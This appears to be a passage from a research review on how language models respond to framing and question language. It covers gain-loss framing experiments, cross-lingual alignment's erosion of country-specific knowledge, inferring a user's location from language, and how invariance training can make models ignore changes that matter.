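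Stating the background in the text helps to show whether a model's sensitivity to wording is error or a reasonable use of evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gautam and colleagues in which the text had already established a person's pronoun. Adding a single sentence about somebody else still made the models' accuracy drop sharply. A model that used pronouns only as evidence would not have been affected by the second person's pronoun once the text had given the first person's, so at least some of this sensitivity is error.

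### Lives saved and lives lost

Models also show the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found in the Asian disease problem. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on a similar problem about an outbreak and on others about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the model chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the wording mentioned either what would be saved or what would be lost. In some trials, the model could first read two, three or four of seven cards with further facts about, for example, cost, timing and side effects.

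The gap in the table is the percentage of choices of the certain option with the "saved" wording minus the percentage with the "lost" wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

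With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without cards. The researchers' threshold required a gap's whole 95% confidence interval to lie less than 10 points from zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards met it.

The gap between the two wordings shrank when the models had more background, but this may not mean that they relied less on the wording. Most of the facts on the cards counted against the gamble. Without cards, the models chose the certain option between 83% and 100% of the time in the "saved" wording, compared with 5% to 70% in the "lost" wording, so further reasons to choose it had much more room to raise the "lost" figure. The gap could therefore shrink even if the models were as sensitive to the wording as before. The change from one prompt to a two-step exchange may also explain part of the drop between no cards and two cards. A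 cleaner test would balance the cards between the options and, in some trials, tell the models that a coin toss had picked the wording.

The models may also have learned a typical answer to the outbreak problem, a famous textbook example, though the researchers did not test this. With cards, almost all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the version in which 400 people "will die for certain". Without the outbreak problem, their gaps were 3 points or less. A learned answer would be neither a response to leaked information nor noise, and a coin-toss announcement might not remove it. Changing the surface details while keeping the numbers would be a better check.

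Models that reason before answering may be less sensitive to such frames. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly, but they describe a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in which the frame affected risky choices by conversational models but not by reasoning models. A model that writes out its reasoning can work out that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 will die, which puts both versions into the same form before it chooses.

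Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) of the advice language models give. Stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer. Converting the probabilities to a standard form first made the advice more consistent, though it would also discard any hint in a doctor's choice of words.

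## When a question's language should change the answer

A model that reduces every question to a standard form must also handle the language the question was asked in. "What percentage of the body is water?" should get the same answer in Korean as in Spanish, but "What is the emergency number?" usually shouldn't, because the number varies by country and the question doesn't name one. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses these examples to show what developers can lose by training a model to treat translations alike.

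The language of the second question matters because it is evidence of where the user is. The probability that an answer *y* is the one the user needs is

Σ P(*y* is right in *c*) × P(the user is in *c* | language),

where the sum runs over the countries *c*. For the water question, the same *y* is right in every country, so the language makes no difference. It also makes no difference once the user has written "I live in Turkey", just as a doctor's hint about the old treatment's survival rate is worth nothing to a patient who already has the figure. So the language should change a factual answer only when the answer depends on the place and the user hasn't named the place. A model that gives 911 in every language is over-merging, and one that gives a different percentage of water in each language is under-merging.

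### What aligning languages gains and loses

Most models learn more from English text than from text in other languages, so they may fail to answer a question in Korean that they can answer in English. Developers try to close this gap with cross-lingual alignment, which brings a model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation closer together.

Han and colleagues judged four alignment methods on transfer and localization. Transfer is the change in accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere, which they took from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Localization is the change in accuracy on questions whose answer varies by country, which they took from BLEnD, a test about everyday life around the world. The BLEnD questions named a country, so the researchers had another model delete the name, leaving the language as the only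 clue to which country was meant. They applied each method to Gemma 12B, a Google model, and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

Two of the methods train the model on translated examples. Multilingual instruction tuning uses about 6,000 English requests and replies, along with their translations into the six languages. Cross-lingual optimization shows the model each reply in both English and another language, and trains it to prefer the one in the language of the request. Both replies have the same content, so the model learns to give Greek speakers the same answer it would give English speakers.

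English steering changes the model's vectors while it answers, without changing its parameters. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's vectors for English questions and its vectors for their translations, then added twice that average to the vectors at layer 20 of 48.

Middle-layer alignment alternates ordinary training with a contrastive loss, a penalty that falls as a sentence's vector moves towards its translation's vector and away from those of unrelated sentences. If a sentence has vector *h* and its translation has vector *h*⁺, the penalty is

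−ln [ exp(cos(*h*, *h*⁺)) / Σ exp(cos(*h*, *h*′)) ],

where the sum runs over the vectors *h*′ of all the candidate sentences in the training batch, including the translation. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the candidates are the translation, with a cosine of 0.8, and one unrelated sentence, with a cosine of 0.6. The penalty is then 0.60. If training moves the cosines to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.37.

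The unrelated sentences stop the model from giving every sentence the same vector. But the formula doesn't account for whether two translations need the same answer, so it pulls the Korean and English versions of the emergency question together just as it does with the water question.

| Method | Accuracy on universal questions | Accuracy on cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.9% | 47.6% |
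| English steering | 59.1% (+0.3) | 47.0% (−0.6) |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7% (+0.9) | 46.9% (−0.7) |
| Cross-lingual optimization | 60.8% (+1.9) | 44.3% (−3.4) |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% (+2.3) | 45.0% (−2.7) |

Every method improved accuracy on the universal questions and reduced it on the cultural ones, and the two with the largest gains also had the largest losses. If every question counted equally, cross-lingual optimization would still raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 36% of users' questions were cultural. But questions don't count equally, because a wrong emergency number can do much more harm than a wrong answer about chemistry.

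The cultural scores also depend on an assumption about where users live. The researchers matched each language to one country, such as Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic, so an answer that was right for Mexico but not Spain counted as wrong. This may partly explain why the unaligned model scored lowest in Arabic (38.9%) and Spanish (39.9%). It can't explain the whole loss from alignment, because middle-layer alignment also lowered accuracy by 6.1 points in Greek, whose speakers mostly live in one country.

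### Recovering the local answers

A lower score could mean that alignment had destroyed the model's local knowledge or only that the model had stopped using it. To find out which, Han and colleagues built a second steering vector from the average difference between questions that named a country and the same questions without it. Adding this vector pushes the model towards the answer it would give if the question named the country.

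The effect depended on the layer. In the model trained by multilingual instruction tuning, adding the local vector at layer 20 raised accuracy on cultural questions from 46.9% to 48.1%, while adding it at layer 28 raised accuracy to 54.5%. Accuracy on universal questions barely changed. The English vector worked best at layer 20, so the researchers combined the two by adding the English vector there and the local one at layer 28.

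This steering raised the cultural-question score of the model trained by cross-lingual optimization from 44.3% to 50.9%, above the original model's score without steering. But the same steering raised the original model's score to 55.4%. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment had suppressed much of the local knowledge and permanently erased some of it. Suppression is well supported, since steering can't supply thousands of facts about daily life in Greece. Permanent erasure is less certain, because a different vector might have recovered more, and even dropping the English vector and keeping the local one raised the score to 51.9%.

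Steering improved the original model from 47.6% to 55.4%. This gain is harder to attribute to alignment, because the model had not been aligned. It contained local knowledge that the language of the question alone did not bring out.

### Local knowledge that models don't use

When Japanese people are asked in English what colour a pumpkin is, they often say green, the usual colour in Japan. If asked about pumpkins in America, they say orange. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found the reverse pattern in GPT-4o, which answered "orange" when asked in Japanese but "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

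They measured this gap in seven models with questions that offered one American answer and one local answer, such as George or Sergey for a common name. In the explicit version, an English question followed a statement such as "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, the question was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and nothing else indicated the country. Models chose the local answer more often in the explicit version, usually by more than 10 percentage points and by as many as 68 for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

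Since the explicit questions were in English, some of the gap might reflect the models' weaker Bengali or Turkish. But the gap shrank greatly when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or the currency, before the implicit question. One extra word can't have improved a model's Turkish, so the models must have treated the question's language as weaker evidence of place than the name of a Turkish dish.

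Naming the country in a prompt can make open-ended writing less varied. The researchers had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories. When the prompt named the country, the versions were more similar to each other for every model, though GPT-4o's increase was too small to distinguish from chance. For the smaller Gemma model, similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368. A language model used as a judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped. A steering vector avoided much of this effect, but it brought out less local knowledge than naming the country did.

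In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year, collected the right answers for 49 places, and put the questions to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer. If models had picked at random among the places where each language is spoken, the figure would have been 26%, since some countries share the American answer.

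Some of the excess is not error, because in 17.5% of responses the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, a reply in Korean listed the dialling codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one, which is a more serious failure. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

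In Mor-Lan and colleagues' test, training models to follow instructions made the American answers more common, and larger models gave them more often. So better models won't necessarily fix the problem, even though Veselovsky and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models. The results may differ because Veselovsky and colleagues made models choose between a local answer and an American one, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues let them write freely and counted the American answer even when it appeared alongside the right local one.

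Some models identify the user's country correctly but don't use it when they answer. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user gave a clue to their country, such as shopping at the French chain Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format, and then asked about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed. The best model from each of four families could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. Its choice of units improved much more slowly, so a model could work out that the user was French and still answer in Fahrenheit.

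Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering nearly closed the gap in the larger ones. This suggests that the larger models had information about the user's country and the units used there, but didn't combine the two without being told to consider the user's background. Measurement units are an easy case because each country has a standard. Even so, people who played the chatbot's part didn't always choose the expected unit. They did so over 85% of the time for the country they knew, and over 75% of the time on average when the clues pointed to an American.

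### When the language outweighs what the user has said

The formula at the start of this section implies that the language should stop mattering once the user has named a country. In practice it often still matters. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a British user's question about literature with "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish.

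One study measured how well three models' answers to questions about everyday life agreed across eight languages, using a version of Fleiss' kappa. Giving the model a nationality, with an instruction such as "You are a person from Mexico", raised average agreement much less than expected, from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma 2 27B and from 0.31 to 0.32 for a small Qwen model.

Resck and colleagues then trained each model to prefer whichever answer it gave in the most languages. Agreement across languages rose by 0.07 to 0.10 even when the prompt gave no nationality, though they acknowledge that adapting to the language is often appropriate then. One of the three models also became worse at following a stated nationality and lost some of its cultural knowledge, but a softer version of the training recovered most of both. They advise using such training only when the user's culture is explicit. Agreement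 alone is a poor goal because a model could reach it by giving a Mexican user the American answer in every language.

Even when a prompt states the user's country, its language may still be relevant to personal advice. Someone in India who writes in Hindi might have different expectations of family life from someone there who writes in English. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) separated the effects of country and language by giving three models ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts stated the country in English and others in the local language. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (family or group first) to 5 (individual first).

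With the country held fixed, switching from English to the local language shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice towards the group by about 0.14 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's towards the individual by about the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change and mainly followed the stated country. Both the shifts and the study are small. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.58, and Gemini's result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. If the shifts are real, at least one model is probably misreading the language. Gemini's advice was already more individualist on average than local survey responses, so its shift took it further from local opinion.

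### The case against reading place from language

A Turkish speaker in Berlin needs the German emergency number. A nurse in Lagos may write in English because she was taught in it at school, and a model that assumes English speakers are in the United States will give her the wrong tax deadline. Even a user who lives where most speakers of their language live may be travelling or asking on behalf of a relative abroad.

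When a language is spoken in many countries, it doesn't show which one a question comes from, even if everyone asks from their home country. French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and that clinical norms and resources differ between these places. Models tend to favour the larger countries when they answer such questions. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers in Spanish over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia.

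Favouring the larger country is sensible for a model that has to give one answer, because it is right more often, but the errors then all fall on users in the smaller country. If 60% of users are in one country and 40% in another, a model that always gives the first country's answer is wrong for every user in the second. Its average accuracy looks tolerable, but those users have no reason to trust it.

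Some developers of cultural datasets and tools therefore prohibit the inference. The guidelines in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) tell annotators not to assign a country to a message only because it is not in English, so "Hola, cómo estás?" is labelled "Unknown". A prompt in *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a system that supplies models with cultural background, also forbids inferring identity from names or language. Such rules make sense when a wrong label would stay attached to a person. They go too far as rules for answering questions, since a model that ignores the language still has to assume some country, and often assumes the United States. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that most of the eight models they tested leaned towards American values when the prompt named no country.

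The objection is stronger when the inference concerns values, because people in a country share a tax deadline but disagree about marriage. Jeripity Venkata treats the gap between a model's advice and the country's average survey response as misalignment, and finds the widest gaps for Nigeria and India. But a woman who asks whether to accept an arranged marriage hasn't asked what the average person in her country thinks, and she may be asking because she disagrees. The models' advice was also outdated for some countries. For example, they gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than recent Japanese survey responses would justify.

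An answer that changes with the language does not necessarily move towards what local people think. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgments vary with the language but only partly match established cultural patterns. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about whether men or women usually do 22 kinds of work. Models asked the same questions directly gave answers that followed the survey fairly closely. When asked for films, podcasts and other media about a person doing the work, they made the person male more often than the survey would suggest. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, prompts in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba took the results further from local opinion than English prompts that named the country, and the shift towards men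 was statistically significant only in the local languages.

Sometimes the language changes only the quality of the answer. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 advice requests that contained no cultural references. A judge model rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the judge wasn't simply marking down Hindi. Most answers also drew on the culture associated with the language. A developer who saw only that Hindi speakers got different advice might therefore mistake some of the drop in quality for localization.

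Medical professionals disagree about whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture of the language used. Bui and colleagues put this question to 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose the same answer everywhere, while 57% in the United States chose adaptation. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Respondents had to choose one rule for all of medicine, so the results may hide agreement about particular kinds of question. For example, a drug works the same way everywhere, but screening guidelines differ between countries. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates these two kinds of question, and no study of which approach leaves patients better off.

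### Infer, ask, or answer for several places

If a question leaves out the country, a model can infer it, ask for it, or answer for several countries at once. The best choice depends on how sure the model is, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how long the alternatives would take to read.

Suppose 70% of the people who use an assistant in Spanish are in Mexico and 30% are in Spain, and we assign invented penalties to its possible responses. A follow-up question has a penalty of 10, because it delays the answer and some users will give up. The other penalties depend on the question. The penalty is 100 for a wrong emergency number and 5 for a wrong date for Mother's Day, and in both cases it is 2 for making the user read two short answers. If the user asks how to challenge a dismissal from work, the penalty is 100 for a wrong explanation and 20 for making them read the law of both countries.

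| Question | Infer Mexico | Ask | Answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| When is Mother's Day? | 1.5 | 10 | 2 |
| How do I challenge a dismissal? | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Each policy works best for one of the questions. For the emergency number, inferring the country would be better than giving both answers only if the model were more than 98% sure of the country. Few languages alone could justify that much confidence, although a phone's location might.

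Current systems fall well short of this. Scienceline reports that in a test of chatbots that people might consult in a mental health crisis, 23 suggested seeking emergency care, but 18 of those initially gave phone numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the numbers were American, and that only just over half of the apps could give the right one even after the user supplied a location. Asking for the user's location is useless if the model doesn't use the answer. Miao and colleagues found the same weakness with measurement units.

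Veselovsky and colleagues report that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context. Declining avoids a wrong guess, but it doesn't help the user unless the model also asks which country they mean.

A model that answers for several places must choose which to include, since a reply in French can't list 29 tax deadlines. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction training led models to list more answers, which made the treatment of countries sharing a language somewhat more even. But the extra answer was often the American one, and the models that listed more answers also showed a stronger American bias. A better list would start with the places where someone writing in that language is most likely to be, and add others where a mistake would be especially harmful.

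A model can also combine the policies by writing, "In Mexico, call 911. In Spain, call 112. If you are somewhere else, tell me where." This uses the language as evidence without hiding the guess, so a user in Honduras can see that the answer may not apply to her. When the stakes are low, the model can name only the country it has assumed.

Stating an assumption works less well when it concerns the user's values, because few people want to read that a model has assumed they defer to their parents. Someone who asks in Hindi whether to accept an arranged marriage may need to know the divorce law where she lives, and the model can infer her country or ask for it. But it should ask how much her parents' wishes matter to her rather than infer it.

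## How tests miss a model that ignores too much

Han and colleagues discovered the harm from language alignment only because they asked questions whose answers vary by country. On questions with the same answer everywhere, alignment seemed only to help. Many tests of language models have the same gap. They change an input in ways that should not matter and count how often the answer changes. A medical assistant that converts every doctor's remark to "five-year survival: 0.85" gets a perfect score on such a test, because the doctor's choice of words never affects its answer. Measuring accuracy as well won't reveal the lost information unless some of the questions depend on the doctor's wording.

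*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 short moral dilemmas. The models listed the morally relevant features of each dilemma, first on its own and then with an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat added. The researchers turned the lists into vectors and compared them using cosine similarity, which averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 across the models. They concluded that the additions had left the content of the lists largely intact, but they acknowledge that a model with generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant.

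They partly guard against this by also comparing each model's lists for unrelated dilemmas, where the average cosine was only 0.57 to 0.69. A model that gave the same list for every dilemma would score 1 on both comparisons, so it would be easy to detect. A model that ignored only details mentioned in passing would be harder to detect. It would still give different lists for different dilemmas, even if it missed a remark that a patient had never agreed to an operation.

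### What an invariance penalty rewards

Invariance training, which penalises a model for answering two versions of an input differently, can produce a model that ignores too much. Yu (2026), in *VERNIER*, applied it to questions about cause and effect. One question gives the probability that a husband sets an alarm and asks whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The second version replaces "husband" and "alarm" with *X*₂ and *X*₃ but keeps the numbers, so the correct answer stays the same.

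Training penalises wrong answers to either version, then adds a penalty for disagreement between them. If the model gives an answer *y* the probability *P*(*y*) in one version and *Q*(*y*) in the other, the added penalty is

½ Σ [*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)] ln [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a developer applies this penalty to frames and asks the model whether a new treatment is better than the old one. The model answers yes with probability 0.6 after "85% survive" and 0.2 after "15% die", so the penalty is 0.36. The penalty falls to zero if the model gives the same probability both times, whether that is 0.5 or 0.9. Yet 0.6 and 0.2 were the correct probabilities in the earlier example, where an informed doctor chose the wording. The formula doesn't account for who chose the words,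 so the penalty is the same whether that doctor or a coin toss decided them.

Yu points out that the penalty for wrong answers stops the model from giving every question the same answer. The penalty can rule out a subtler shortcut only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer on some training example. If the frame makes no difference in any training pair, a model that has learned when frames matter will have the same loss as one that has learned to ignore them all. This is harmless for Yu's questions, because renaming a variable never changes the answer, but a doctor's choice of frame sometimes should change it.

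### Where the right answer is provable

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, looked for this shortcut in a problem where one can prove mathematically which changes affect the answer.

Suppose a county wants to keep just enough roads to connect its towns, at the lowest total cost. The roads it keeps form a minimum spanning tree. If no two roads cost the same, the county should drop a road exactly when it is the most expensive one on some loop. With three towns and roads A–B costing 30, B–C costing 40 and A–C costing 50, the county drops A–C. Now add two more towns, D and E, joined by a road costing 5.

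| Change to the map | Original roads to keep |
|---|---|
| None | A–B and B–C |
| Join D to A by a road costing 10 | A–B and B–C |
| Also join E to C by a road costing 20 | A–B |
| Instead, leave out D and E and cut the cost of A–C to 25 | A–B and A–C |

A single connecting road can't create a loop, because anyone who leaves the old towns by that road has to return by it. So the decisions about the original roads stand, whatever lies on the other side. Two connecting roads do create a loop, through D and E, and B–C is the most expensive road on it. Cutting the cost of A–C also makes B–C unnecessary, without adding anything to the map.

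Dong and Qin used these three kinds of change on random graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by lines (edges) that each have a numerical weight. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to label each edge as in or out of the tree. They proved that attaching a second graph by one edge never changes the correct label of an original edge. For the other two changes, a separate program computed the correct answer.

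The model had a fault after ordinary training on graphs of 16 vertices. Dong and Qin tested it on graphs of 64 vertices, then attached another 64 by one edge. The model changed at least one original label in 53% to 66% of the graphs it had previously labelled perfectly. It did so about as often when they added the same material without the connecting edge.

They then trained versions of the model to be invariant to one-edge attachments and tested them on 16-vertex graphs with 16 vertices attached. The table gives results for ordinary training and four of the seven kinds of invariance training. An unwanted change is a label that changes after a one-edge attachment. A response is a prediction that changes on an edge whose correct label has changed.

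| Training | Unwanted changes | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to changed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Correct labels for graphs with attachments, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| The same labels and a strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Weak penalty on internal representations | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

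Every kind of invariance training reduced the unwanted changes and barely affected accuracy on unedited graphs. But the models became much worse at detecting when an attachment mattered. In the example with towns, they would often keep B–C after the route through D and E had made it unnecessary.

A developer who checked sensitivity only by changing a cost inside the graph would have missed this. With the strong penalty, the model both ignored the one-edge attachment and handled the changed cost correctly on 98.9% of perfectly solved graphs, up from 97.0%, so training would have appeared to improve the model with no downside.

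If wrongly keeping an answer is as bad as wrongly changing it, the strong penalty alone reduces total errors only when fewer than about 7% of attachments should change the answer.

Dong and Qin argue that because no attachment in training changed the answer, the models could meet the training objective by responding less to attached material in general. Even without the penalty, training the model on correctly labeled graphs with harmless attachments lowered the response to 76.9%. Yu similarly found that most of the effect came from training on both versions of a question, while the penalty mainly increased the agreement between them. A developer who trains a model on reworded questions, always with the original answer, therefore runs the same risk even without an invariance penalty.

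The experiment doesn't completely isolate the cause. The two-edge attachments used connecting edges with unusually low weights, and Dong and Qin kept only the attachments that changed an answer. The other control lowered an edge weight inside the graph. Any of these differences might have contributed to the gap between the two response rates. The drawback of training was also easier to see on 64-vertex graphs, where accuracy and both kinds of response fell.

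The spanning-tree problem itself does not force this trade-off. A graph divides into blocks, which are parts that stay connected if any single vertex is deleted. Towns A, B and C form a block. A single road to D leaves that block intact, but two roads join all five towns into one block. When Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained model on each block separately, the unwanted changes disappeared, and the response rates were 98.1% for two-edge attachments and 99.5% for changed costs.

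Running the invariance-trained models block by block recovered only part of what they had lost. For example, the response of the model trained with labels and a strong penalty rose from 68.9% to 73.4%. The method also requires knowing in advance which parts of an input can affect each other. For spanning trees, this can be worked out from graph theory, but there is no comparable rule for which words in a doctor's sentence can affect a patient's choice.

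### The same failure in images and captions

Researchers first described excessive invariance in models that classify images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network they could run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. Some of those numbers determined the label, and the rest had no effect on it. They combined the label numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as the first. They produced similar failures in a standard network that can't be run backwards.

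Training a model to resist small changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that reads handwritten digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that the model would label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits. The model agreed with human readers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that such small changes could never turn one digit into another.

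Tests of language models have paired edits that should change the response with edits that should not since at least 2018, when Niu and Bansal tested dialogue models on both, as Dong and Qin describe. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) ran a similar test on nine models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Lee paraphrased captions for 40,000 photographs, and also changed an object, a colour or a number in the captions.

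The large version of SigLIP was nearly as steady under paraphrase as the CLIP models. Its scores moved by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the CLIP models. But it scored the original caption above the altered one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the CLIP models did so 87% to 91% of the time. A test that used only paraphrases would have made SigLIP and the CLIP models look similar. Lee's program swapped words without checking the photographs, so some altered captions may still have been true, but that problem affected every model equally.

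### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Even without invariance training, language models can over-merge by treating a new question as a famous one it closely resembles. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, the chameleons can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

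In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits like this one. A model might fail an easy version because it can't follow the logic, so for 64 of the puzzles they also put the easy version's logic in an unfamiliar setting, where, for example, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version, familiar wording | Easy version, new setting |
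|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, so the familiar wording accounted for at least part of their failure. These models are now old, and the gap between the two settings was already small for o3, which reasons at length before it answers.

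Newer models still make the mistake when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 30 riddles and 30 altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

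A sensible expectation of a trick wouldn't fully explain the models' errors. Both versions end with "How is this possible?", which usually suggests a trick, but people read the same words and mostly gave the plain answer. The errors also followed the models' memory of particular riddles. The researchers tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

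*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses whether to switch doors after the host opens one. The paper changes the rules so that the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. This is a single problem with no matching control, so it adds an example but is weak evidence about the cause.

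### A paired test for framing

To check that a model trained to ignore frames still notices what matters, testers have to vary the frame itself in a case where it should matter. Changing only the new treatment's survival rate, from 85% to 60%, would repeat the mistake of testing Dong and Qin's models only on changed costs. A model could respond perfectly to new survival rates and still have learned to disregard every hint in a doctor's wording.

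One test keeps the two descriptions of the treatment and varies how one is chosen. The model reads that the new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the standard one. In one condition, a coin toss decided whether the leaflet would use "85% survive" or "15% die". In another, a doctor who knows which treatment is better chose the words, and the model also reads that she says "85% survive" for about 90% of better treatments and 60% of worse ones. In a third, she says "15% die" at those rates instead. The model then estimates the probability that the new treatment is better.

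| Who chose the words | Correct answer after "85% survive" | Correct answer after "15% die" |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The doctor | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A doctor with the reverse habits | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A model that ignores all frames answers 0.5 throughout. It is right about the coin toss and wrong about both doctors, so it would get full marks on a test that included only the coin toss. A model that simply responds favorably to the word "survive" gets the direction right for the first doctor and wrong for the second. Only a model that accounts for the speaker can pass every condition.

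The test should ask for a probability as well as a recommendation, because with some stakes a patient should make the same choice after either frame. It should also vary the random device, because a model trained on these prompts might otherwise learn to ignore frames whenever it reads the word "coin", and then fail when a printer assigns the leaflets at random. Leong's experiments showed that people's answers are a poor standard for the coin toss.

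Stating how often the doctor uses each phrase makes the correct answers provable, but it also turns the test into an exercise in Bayes' rule. Real doctors don't give this information. A more natural version would say only that the doctor knows both treatments and described the new one in her own words. Evidence about how people speak then supports a higher estimate after "85% survive", but not an exact figure, so the test could score only the direction of the difference.

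Developers could also train on both kinds of pair, so that a model could no longer do well in training by ignoring every frame. Dong and Qin suggest this for graphs but did not try it. They leave open whether a model that learned to respond to one kind of change would also respond to kinds that were not in its training.

### Why certification fails for wording

Dong and Qin could prove that a one-edge attachment was harmless because the graph contained everything that determined the answer. A message usually leaves some of that out, so no one can be sure from two sentences alone that replacing one with the other preserves the right answer. A model in use often has to guess who chose the words, even though a test can specify this.

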